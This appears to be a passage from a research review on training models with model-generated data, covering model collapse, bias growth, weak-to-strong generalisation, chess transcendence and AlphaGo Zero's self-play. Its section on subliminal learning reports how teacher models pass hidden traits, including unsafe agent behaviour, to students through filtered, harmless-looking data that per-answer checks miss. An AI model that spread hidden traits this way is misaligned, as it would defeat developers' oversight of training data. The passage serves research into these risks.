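The best-known experiment appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in 2024. Shumailov, Gal and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model from Meta, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on these continuations. They ran nine rounds under two conditions, one with no original text in the training data and one with a random 10% of the original text added in every round.

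Their measure was perplexity on real test articles, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The first model scored 34, which is about as uncertain as a choice between 34 equally likely tokens. Without original text, later models lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which presumably means that they ended between 54 and 62. That is a large loss, but OPT-125m had scored 115 before any training on wikitext2, so the later models had still learned much of the task from synthetic data. With 10% original text the damage was minor. (The two conditions also differed in training length, at five passes over the data against ten, so the comparison isn't entirely clean.)

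The later models wrote more of the text that the first model rated as very likely, so their output became less varied. They also made new errors, producing some text that the first model would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-round model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Part of this probably comes from how the models generated text. Shumailov and colleagues used five-way beam search, which keeps the five most likely partial continuations at each step and drops the rest. Like a low temperature, it favours likely text in every round, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of training on generated text. A penalty on repeated phrases pushed the models towards worse continuations and doubled perplexity.

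Alemohammad and colleagues compared three loops for training successive image models on earlier models' output. In the fully synthetic loop, each model trained only on generated images. The synthetic augmentation loop also kept a fixed set of real images, and the fresh data loop added new real images every round. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the fresh data loop avoided degradation. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) describes the degradation as a steady fall in image quality and diversity. Alemohammad and colleagues named it model autophagy disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease.

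The result for the augmentation loop is surprising because it suggests that keeping the original data isn't enough to prevent collapse. But Bertrand and colleagues soon reported that such a loop need not collapse if the share of synthetic data is low enough, at least when each round fine-tunes an existing model.

### Replacement and accumulation compared

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that accumulating data bounds the error in linear regression, and they also tested accumulation on three kinds of neural network. Their language models had 9 million to 125 million parameters and trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In each round, a newly initialised model trained either on the previous model's stories alone or on those stories plus all the earlier data.

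Over five rounds, the error on test stories rose for every model size when each model's output replaced the earlier training data. It rose at both sampling temperatures tested, and faster at 0.3 than at 1.0. When the output was added to the earlier data instead, the error stayed level or fell.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers tested replacement with synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated ones. The models still got worse, but more slowly, as the regression theory predicts. The fall in error under accumulation is harder to interpret because each model made one pass over its data, so the fifth model trained for about five times as many steps as the first. Training the first model for longer on the original stories might have reduced its error just as much.

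GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic. The original stories still protected later models because the test used the same kind of story.

The other two kinds of network behaved differently. One was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data step by step, used to generate three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. Under replacement, its error jumped in the first synthetic round and then barely changed for the rest of the eight rounds, while under accumulation it stayed roughly constant. The other was a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images, trained on photographs of celebrities. Under replacement, it eventually produced only a single kind of face. Under accumulation, the models kept the major differences between faces, such as gender, but stopped generating details like glasses and accessories,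 and their error rose slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that models in an earlier study, which had a different design and a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even under accumulation, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

### One run, several verdicts

Whether these runs count as model collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues identified eight in 2025, according to Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. Four are enough to produce opposite verdicts on the same run:

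| Collapse means that... | Faces, accumulation | Molecules, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Error grows without bound | Unclear: it was still rising slowly | No: it levelled off |
| Later models are worse than the first | Yes | Yes |
| Rare features disappear | Yes: glasses and accessories | Average error can't show this |
| Output loses most of its resemblance to the original | No | Average error can't show this |

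Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the first definition, but a handful of rounds can't show whether a slow rise in error will ever stop. They also count the molecule run as a failure of replacement, although its error was bounded, so strictly it didn't collapse by their definition.

*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) uses the second definition. It cites the same work on accumulation and concludes that accumulation only mitigates the disorder, because the models' performance levels off below that of the first model. It then presents a training method and reports that the method completely prevents the decline in the augmentation loop. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) also defines collapse as falling performance.

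The last two definitions are what Shumailov and colleagues call early and late collapse. Early collapse does not necessarily lower performance on a typical test. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) studied language models trained from scratch in such a loop, and according to Guo and colleagues' summary, correctness persisted while diversity declined. Whether a developer would call that loop stable or failed depends on whether they need varied text or only correct answers.

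### What happens to the structure of language

Guo and colleagues asked which parts of language disappear, and in what order. They borrowed their predictions from experiments in which people learn an invented language from one another in a chain. Such languages get easier to learn as they are passed along. In 2015, Kirby and colleagues showed that these languages become compositional, meaning their parts combine in regular ways, only if people also have to use them to communicate, and that they degenerate otherwise.

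Guo and colleagues used two language models with seven billion parameters each, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, in place of people. In every round the current model wrote 50,000 passages at temperature 0.8, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on the passages they kept. After ten rounds they compared three conditions: keeping every passage, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the 70% that a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored highest. It scored each passage on how well a reader could answer questions from it and summarise it, and on whether its statements were consistent.

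Their measure of compositional structure is the correlation between how close two sentences are in meaning and how close they are in grammatical form. For LLaMA-2-7B without a filter, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by round 3, then fell to 0.31 by round 10. Random filtering made little difference, with a final value of 0.33. With the quality filter, the correlation reached 0.51 in round 5 and was still 0.48 at the end. Scores on a separate test of how well the models handled new combinations of familiar words showed the same pattern, and Mistral-7B gave nearly the same results.

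The early rise matters because the usual accounts of collapse predict only decline. It could mean that self-training builds structure, or only that it removes inconsistencies from messy human text. To rule out the second explanation, the researchers started another chain from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The measure rose there too, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, a third of the original rise. Removing inconsistencies could therefore still account for much of the original rise.

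While compositional structure improved, the models were already losing irregular forms. By round 3 they had lost 11% of irregular English verb forms and had replaced rare ones with invented regular forms such as "wringed". Common forms like "went" mostly survived all ten rounds. The share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87% in English, from 48% to 70% in German and from 71% to 91% in Turkish. The researchers measured compositional structure and sentence types in English only. The group of sentence types that includes rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was Ann who called" lasted about four rounds on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted nearly nine.

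The quality filter slowed these losses but didn't stop them. Irregular verb forms still fell by 15% over ten rounds, compared with 43% without a filter. The filter's success is also limited evidence for closed loops, because the judge was larger than the models it judged. Guo and colleagues got the same effect with a judge from a different family of models, which makes it less likely that the first judge favoured text like its own. They didn't test whether the seven-billion-parameter models could have sustained the structure by grading themselves.

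### Social bias

Repeated training on synthetic data can also strengthen a model's initial bias. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies the model wrote itself. They tested for bias by asking the model to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician, for real biographies. They measured the gender gap as the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, combined across professions.

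In some runs the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens, and in others it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples. Training either continued from the previous round's model or restarted from an earlier one. The researchers also ran a control that reused the human biographies every time. After the first pass on human text and four further rounds, the results were:

| Training data in the four further rounds | Gender gap (points) | MMLU score |
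|---|---|---|
| None (first pass only) | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| The same human biographies | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Completed biographies, continued training | 20.4 | 33.8% |
| Completed biographies, restarted training | 18.3 | 39.3% |
| New biographies, continued training | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| New biographies, restarted training | 19.7 | 39.4% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. With continued training, the MMLU score fell about as much on model-completed biographies as on the human biographies used as a control, so most of the drop came from training repeatedly on one narrow kind of text. But the gender gap widened only when a model had written the data.

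Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first synthetic round supports this, since the gap widened by between 2.7 and 4.3 points across the four versions while the MMLU score changed by less than two. Their other argument, that perplexity improved as bias grew, is weaker because they measured perplexity on each round's own training data. Lower perplexity there can mean that the text had become more predictable, and perplexity also fell in the control.

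There is also little evidence that the gap grows steadily. In the runs with new biographies and continued training, it peaked at 18.8 points in round 2 and was back down to 13.5 by round 5, when the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing. In one of the restarted runs, the gap for nurses went from 8 points in round 3 to 49 in round 4 and 12 in round 5. The results show that synthetic training tends to widen the gap, but with swings that large, they are weak evidence of how it changes from round to round.

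### Models that train on each other

The web text that a model trains on will include output from other developers' models as well as its own. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, simulated this with pairs of models. Both models trained on a shared collection of books. One also had a private set of science questions, and the other had a private set of school maths problems. In each round, the researchers pooled text written by both models and trained each model on a mixture of the pool and its own original data.

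These are the prediction errors for a pair of Llama 3.2 models with one billion parameters, after 15 rounds (lower is better):

| Share of synthetic data | Science model on science | Maths model on maths | Science model on maths | Maths model on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rounds | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| None | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Half | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| All | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

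When half the training data was synthetic, each model nearly matched the other in the other's subject and lost almost nothing in its own. When all the data was synthetic, the maths model became much worse at maths. Larger models and groups of three showed a similar pattern.

A student can improve far beyond its earlier performance by learning from a peer. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the peer's private data comes from outside the student's training loop. Neither model surpassed the specialist it learned from. The models also wrote their synthetic text in response to prompts from the private datasets, so they may have passed on some of the real questions.

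The same exchange made the models more alike. Vu and colleagues compared the two models' answers using a similarity score that equals 1 when the meanings are identical. On the science questions, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 with half synthetic data and fell to 0.70 without any. On the shared books, it rose from 0.50 to 0.64, but it reached 0.59 even when the models never saw each other's text, so common source material explains much of that increase. More similar models are likely to share more errors, which would make them less useful as checks on one another.

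### Which difference between the loops matters most

The studies differ in four main respects:

| Experiment | Real data after the first round | Filter | Decoding | Start of each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | None or 10% | None | Beam search | Pre-trained model |
| Children's stories | None, or all of it (20% of the data by the fifth model) | None | Temperature 0.3 or 1.0 | New model |
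| Language structure | None | None, random or quality | Mainly temperature 0.8 | Base model |
| Completed biographies | About half of each text | None | Temperature 0.9 | Restarted or continued |
| Mutual training | None, half or all | None | Not varied | Continued |

The studies' disagreement over average error is best explained by whether the original data stays in the training set. Three of the studies varied this while holding most other things constant, and in all three, models trained only on synthetic data did worse. Keeping some original data seems to matter more than the exact share. Keeping a tenth was enough to prevent most of the decline in performance on Wikipedia text, and models trained on children's stories showed no decline when the original share had fallen to a fifth.

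Decoding settings affected how fast models declined more than whether they declined. A lower temperature made the error on children's stories rise faster, and in the study by Guo and colleagues, it made compositional structure peak in round 2 instead of round 4. Restarting from an earlier model limited the damage in the biography experiment. After four rounds on synthetic text, the MMLU score was above 39% with restarts but below 34% with continued training. Restarting did not prevent decline in the children's stories experiment, where models started afresh every round and still got worse under replacement.

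Filtering is the only one of the four that preserved a measured ability without real data. This result comes from one study and required a filter that could distinguish good passages from bad ones.

Retained real data protects rare features and fairness much less reliably than it protects average error. Glasses disappeared from the generated faces even though every original photograph stayed in the training set. In the completed biographies, people had written nearly half of each text, and the gender gap still widened, presumably because the other half repeated the model's associations between gender and work. Much of the remaining disagreement, including the one over Alemohammad's augmentation loop, may therefore arise because researchers measure different things, since a fixed set of real data can stop the average error from growing while later models remain less varied than the first.

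## Experiments with weak, mixed or faulty teachers

Most students in the last section learned from earlier versions of themselves and got worse. A student can do better if it learns from many teachers who make different mistakes, or if it already knows more than its teacher. It can also pick up a teacher's faults from training data that looks harmless.

### Chess players below a rating cap

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that only imitates weak chess players can beat all of them. They made three training sets from about a billion games on the website Lichess, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They trained a 50-million-parameter model on each set to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They gave the models no board positions, rules or judgments of which moves were good.

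The models then played Stockfish, a chess program, at three of its levels. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, where a model picks each move with the probability it predicts for the players, they didn't exceed their caps. The model capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap even at the low temperature.

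Zhang and colleagues explain this with a theory that assumes all the players face the same positions and contribute equally to the data. A model that copies the mixture does as well as the average player, so it can't beat the best one. Low temperature turns the mixture into a majority vote, which removes errors that few players share. A model may even surpass its teacher when it learns from a single careless player. Suppose the player chooses the best of 30 legal moves half the time and a random legal move otherwise. The best move then has a probability of about 52% and every other move about 2%, so a model that always plays the most likely move plays perfectly. Low temperatures speed up the loss of rare words when models copy one another, but losing rare moves helps here because most of them are blunders.

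The 1000 model's games fit this account. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that Stockfish ranked best from 23% to 30%. The chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. The improvement came mostly from a few positions where the choice of move mattered a lot.

It is less clear why the third model failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players vary less in their mistakes, so a vote removes fewer of them. In common positions, the variety of moves did fall as the cap rose. But this comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. The other two models also levelled off at about 1500, so a limit on how well models of this design can learn chess might also explain the result.

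Imitation alone can produce stronger play than this. *CHSM8* (2026) describes another model trained only to predict moves, which won 163 of 200 games against the older 1500 model and lost 7, a lead of about 363 rating points. The newer model's developers expected this gap because the 1500 model was trained only on games by weaker players.

### Choosing the right expert, and combining several

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the removal of scattered errors "denoising" and adds two other ways a model can outperform every person it imitates.

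With skill selection, the model follows whichever expert knows the subject. In an invented example, a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 30% of programming questions, while a programmer has the opposite record. Each averages 60% on an even mix of the two. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that copies the mixture is right 78% of the time, even at a temperature of 1. If they write equally about both fields, the model is right 60% of the time. The gain depends on people writing more about what they know.

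With skill generalisation, the model answers questions that no single expert can. One expert may know where a person was born, and another may know which river runs through that town. A model trained on both experts could work out which river runs through the person's birthplace.

Abreu and colleagues tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about people, places and other things that don't exist, so the models couldn't already know the answers:

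| Route | What the experts knew | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors | Over 80% with 100 experts |
| Selection | Each knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mostly about those | Nearly 100% with enough experts |
| Generalisation | Each knew one cluster of facts, and no expert could answer the test questions | 34%, against 20% for simple guessing rules |

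The model in the last row was trained on 80,000 examples of combined facts that a single expert could supply. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of these examples, but the experts can supply only a limited number. More varied wording raised accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it above 60%, because each step then required only knowledge that one expert had.

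Generalisation is the most relevant route for a student meant to solve problems its teachers couldn't. It was also the weakest in this test, even though the experts there made no errors. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills, and Zhang and colleagues caution that denoising provides no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

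### Students stronger than their teachers

Earlier researchers had trained students at least as capable as their teachers. In 2018, Furlanello and colleagues trained "born-again" networks, which have the same design as their teacher. Noisy Student (Xie and colleagues, 2020) used students as large as the teacher or larger and added noise during their training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues point out that these students started from scratch and also had correct labels, so they did not learn from the teacher alone.

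Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted to know what happens when a much weaker teacher supplies all the labels. They were interested because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They compared three models on each task:

1. A small pretrained model trains on correct labels and becomes the teacher. It then labels a fresh set of examples.
2. A large pretrained model trains on those labels and becomes the student.
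3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, to show what it could achieve with a perfect teacher. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copies its teacher exactly has a PGR of zero.

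The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the training computation of the smallest. Students beat their teachers in nearly every case, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of going through intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Small |
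| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when the models were close in size | Large |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10% | None |

The student could beat its teacher because it had learned much of what it needed from its earlier training on text. The teacher's labels mainly showed it which task to do. The results are therefore weaker evidence about students whose teachers already know everything the students know. Burns and colleagues also warn that their models had been trained on text by people who could do these tasks well, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out. No such text would exist for abilities beyond the human level.

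In the chess experiment, using a chain of intermediate models, each teaching a slightly larger one, worked better than a single large step. EleutherAI tried something closer to a closed loop, in which a student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy of the same model learned from the new labels. Repeating this twice did not consistently improve on the first student. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the chain helped because each round brought in a more capable model.

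### How students copy their teacher's mistakes

The students also learned some of their teachers' errors. Their rate of agreement with the teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is only possible if they gave some of the same wrong answers. When the difference in size between student and teacher was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have increased the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language questions, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

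More labels can therefore make the problem worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than the teacher.

Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not easily reproduce the mistakes of smaller ones, at least from limited data.

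They also reduced the copying by encouraging the student to trust its own judgement. In the simplest version, which EleutherAI describes, the student trains on a blend of two labels:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer

If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30%, the student leans towards yes, and α is one half, the student trains towards 65% instead of 30%. A method of this kind raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and the largest student, but it was slightly harmful for smaller students. EleutherAI tested it with a student of eight billion parameters and saw better results on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was small enough to be due to chance. Like sharpening, the method reinforces confident mistakes.

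### Later attempts to close the gap

Some recent results come much closer to the ceiling. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether each of its answers was right. They then trained students only on the answers that scored highest. These are their average accuracies on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science:

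| Student's training | OLMo2-13B (teacher: 43.1%) | Qwen3-14B (teacher: 52.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random selection of the teacher's answers | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Teacher's answers after filtering | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct answers | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Both students did far better than their teachers before any training on the teachers' labels. By Burns and colleagues' measure, the untrained OLMo student would already have recovered 81% of the gap, and training on random labels would have raised this only to 83%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure the gain relative to the untrained student's performance, which gives 12% for random labels and 96% for filtered ones. Their measure better isolates what the student gained from the teacher's labels.

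Filtering worked well on the general-knowledge questions because it was accurate. With Qwen's smallest model as the teacher, 98% of the answers that passed were correct. On competition maths, nearly a third of the selected answers were wrong, yet a four-billion-parameter student improved from 10.9% to 22.0%, close to the 22.9% it reached with correct answers. Its teacher solved only about 4% of the test problems. But the student also reached 19.6% with random labels from the same teacher, so most of the gain didn't depend on the filter.

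Uzunoğlu and colleagues also report that gains accumulated when each student became the next teacher, and that this chain beat teaching the larger students directly. This result favours iteration more than EleutherAI's does, but the method still depends on outside information because its filter was trained on correct labels. Those labels could come from a different set of questions, although the filter worked less well when the type of task changed.

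Anthropic reports an even larger improvement from having its Claude models do the research. Two of its researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days, using a student of four billion parameters and a teacher of half a billion. Copies of Claude reached 0.97 on the same problem after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder, nine copies took part, each with access to a server that evaluated its attempts, and the improvement vanished when Anthropic tried the method in production. Repeated access to test scores may have been part of the reason, because it lets researchers find methods that suit one test.

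These results make it more plausible that a weak teacher can bring out nearly everything a stronger student model already knows. They don't yet show that it can do so without correct labels at some stage, or that it can teach abilities the student didn't acquire in pretraining.

### Strong teachers that made a student worse

A better teacher doesn't guarantee a better student. In *Compete then Collaborate*, Kim (2026) had commercial models from several companies solve programming problems and kept only the solutions that passed automatic tests. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Grok provided the training data for the main experiment. The student was the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model that already programmed well.

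When the student learned to imitate the combined solutions, its score on 68 unseen competition problems fell from 5.9% to 2.9%. When it instead practised on the problems and received rewards for passing tests, its score peaked at 8.8% and ended at 7.4%. Kim concludes that teachers are more useful for building a set of checkable problems than for supplying answers to copy.

The evidence for this is very weak. Of 68 problems, the original student solved four, the imitator two, and the rewarded student six at its best. Even if the rewarded student solved everything the imitator did plus four more, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in eight between equally good students. That six is also the best of several scores on the same problems, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

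The evidence that imitation didn't help is somewhat better. On 150 easier problems, students trained on the solutions of just one teacher also did worse than the original model. This happened with all three teachers, and with both the 7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter one. The losses ranged from 2.0 to 7.4 percentage points. But these students trained on only 197 problems, so the harm may come from narrow training rather than from imitation itself. The rewarded student didn't use the teachers' solutions, and the competition problems were already public, so its improvement is weak evidence about the value of having several teachers.

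A teacher may help less if it is too much stronger than its student. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), game-playing agents improved by imitating stronger players, but they benefited less when the gap in skill was too large, probably because they couldn't yet learn from the stronger players' strategies.

### Traits that pass through a filter

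All the faults so far are visible, at least in principle, as wrong answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student takes on a teacher's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

1. The researchers instruct a model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
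2. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A student trains on the remaining lists without ever seeing the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it now says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for some animals, in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They reported that the student has to start from the same base model as the teacher, or a very similar one. A possible explanation is that the instruction to love cats slightly changes what the teacher writes on every subject. If the student has nearly the same internal structure, learning to reproduce those changes would also move it towards loving cats. Training a different model on the same numbers needn't have that effect.

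Later experiments support a weaker version of this condition. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) finds that traits pass much less strongly between different models than between copies of the same model. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) finds that transfer between model families is noisier, but that larger datasets can transmit a hidden trait more precisely. A trait that seems absent in a small trial might therefore appear when developers generate more data.

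Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The effect depended heavily on the size of that addition, called its rank. Qwen mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model.

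It also depended on the standard instruction that precedes each conversation. At rank 32, removing the instruction the student was trained with reduced the rate from 50% to 13%. But a different instruction, used in both training and testing, produced rates as high as 98%. The effect can therefore be strong, but only under conditions that are hard to predict. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so it isn't clear whether their explanation covers the original results with GPT models.

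Some studies of how students pick up traits from their teachers used harmless preferences and lists of numbers, but others have reported similar transfer with more realistic data. *Imprinting* (2026) finds that students trained on ordinary answers can pick up a teacher's tendency to avoid or accept harm along with its skill. The experiments focus on places in the text where two teachers with opposite tendencies would choose different words. These places made up about 2% of the text and included common words such as "how", so a person reading the answers would be unlikely to notice them.

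*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that students picked up unsafe behaviour from records of teacher agents carrying out tasks, even after a filter had removed the visible signs of it. The remaining visible actions were, if anything, more cautious than an ordinary model's, so copying them should have made the student safer. The study also suggests that the filtering itself may pass on the trait. If a teacher's unsafe tendency affects which of its answers are removed, the selection of remaining tasks carries information about that tendency, even when every remaining answer is harmless.

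This kind of fault matters especially in self-training, because developers often start each new student from the same base model as its teacher. A verifier that checks answers one at a time can't catch it, since the answers may all be correct.

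## Games and formal proofs: search with exact rules

The students in the last section mostly surpassed weak teachers by using what they had learned in pretraining. Game programs are a harder test because they can start from random play, with no earlier knowledge. The best known is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory by placing stones.

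### How AlphaGo Zero trains

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes in a position and gives a probability p for each possible move, along with a forecast v of who will win. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a loop that runs roughly like this:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, a tree search explores possible continuations. It starts with the moves the network favours and uses the network's forecasts to judge the positions they lead to.
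2. The search returns most often to the moves that turn out well. The share of its visits that each move receives, π, becomes its recommendation.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z.
4. Training moves p towards π and v towards z.
5. The updated network guides the next search.

For each position, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term falls as the network gets better at forecasting the winner, and the second falls as it gets better at predicting the search's choices.

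Suppose the network assigns a probability of 60% to a tempting move and 10% to a quiet one. A search with 1,000 visits finds a strong reply to the tempting move, so it spends only 150 visits there and 750 on the quiet move. The network is then trained toward these shares, 15% and 75%. The next search starts with the better move and can look further ahead.

The search is the amplification step and the training is the distillation step, as in Christiano's proposal. Most of the computing goes into amplification. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced the successor, AlphaZero, which used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 to train the network. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go without human games and beat a leading program in each.

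### Measuring one round

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same kind of loop, which they call Expert Iteration. They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and measured its two steps separately.

The first teacher was a search with no network, which judged moves by playing 10,000 simulated games with random moves. A network trained to imitate it won 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead, so distillation kept essentially all of the teacher's strength. A search guided by this network beat the original search in 97% of games. A version of the original with twice as many simulations would have beaten it in only 56% of games.

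The network largely determines where the guided search begins, but its influence fades with more trials, so the results can correct the network's mistakes. At each step, the search picks the move with the highest sum of its average result so far, a bonus for rarely tried moves, and 100p/(n + 1), where p is the network's probability for the move and n is the number of times the search has tried it. For a move with p = 50%, the last term is 50 before any trials, 0.5 after 99 and 0.05 after 999.

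Distillation doesn't always work this well. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work on Atari games in which a network fell well short of the search it imitated, even with 800,000 examples. In Hex, a network trained on the search's full distribution of visits was about 50 rating points stronger than one trained only on the chosen moves, although the two predicted those moves about equally well.

After further rounds, the networks comfortably outperformed earlier searches. They improved consistently, with little variation among five training runs. Keeping all the earlier data worked slightly better than keeping only the most recent moves, even though weaker searches had produced the older examples.

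### What search adds and what the network keeps

Go programs and players have Elo ratings, and a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten to one. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) collects several of the ratings below. The approximate ratings with search come from a chart by Silver and Hassabis.

| Player | Learned from | Without search | With search |
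|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, first version | Human games, then self-play | about 2,200 | about 3,100 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Human games, then self-play | not given | about 3,700 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Self-play | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| Top human professionals | | | 3,600 to 3,800 |

Search adds 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating. Taken literally, that gap would make the version with search about a 200,000-to-one favourite against the network alone. Without search, the network is weaker than the top professionals, so the claim that AlphaGo Zero surpassed people depends on search.

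The network retains much of the strength gained through search. Without search, it plays about as well as the first AlphaGo did with search. It always remains weaker than its own search because every improvement in the network also improves the search built on it.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The two programs also differed in design, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of training on human games. DeepMind made a closer comparison by training a version of AlphaGo Zero on human games. That version learned faster at first but ended up weaker than the one trained by self-play.

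Search during training isn't strictly necessary. Liu and Wang's program, QZero, learned Go from self-play without it, training on seven graphics processors for five months. They estimate its rating at 2,000 to 2,100, close to that of the first AlphaGo's network. The rating comes from an online platform, so the comparison is loose, and QZero used far less hardware than AlphaZero. The experiment therefore can't show whether learning with search is more efficient.

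### Why mistakes do not simply pile up

The rules of Go score every finished game correctly, so self-play can correct mistakes that would go uncorrected in a loop that only copies a teacher. If the network overrates a type of position, it will steer towards such positions and lose more often than it predicted. Training on those losses lowers its estimate. Because the scores come from outside the network, the information limit on closed loops doesn't apply.

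Self-play also keeps the training signal informative. A program that plays itself always faces an equally strong opponent, so each side wins about half the games, and a game's result is most informative when both sides are equally likely to win.

Self-training can fail when real results have too little influence, as it did with QZero. QZero normally learns the value of a move from its own estimate of the next position, so it learns directly from the actual result only for the last move of a game. In all three of Liu and Wang's attempts to start training this way, the network came to give identical values for everything and never recovered, although its training error stayed low. When they began by training on the final results of whole games, all three attempts succeeded, and QZero could then learn from its own estimates. The sample is small, with three attempts at each method.

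AlphaGo Zero also guarded against bad updates by replacing the current version only when a new one beat it, as Anthony and colleagues describe. They found no need for this test in Hex, and AlphaZero dropped it.

### Losing to strategies that never came up in training

All these corrections depend on the mistake occurring in a game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for mistakes that self-play had missed in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an attacking program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo and let it query that copy's network without limit.

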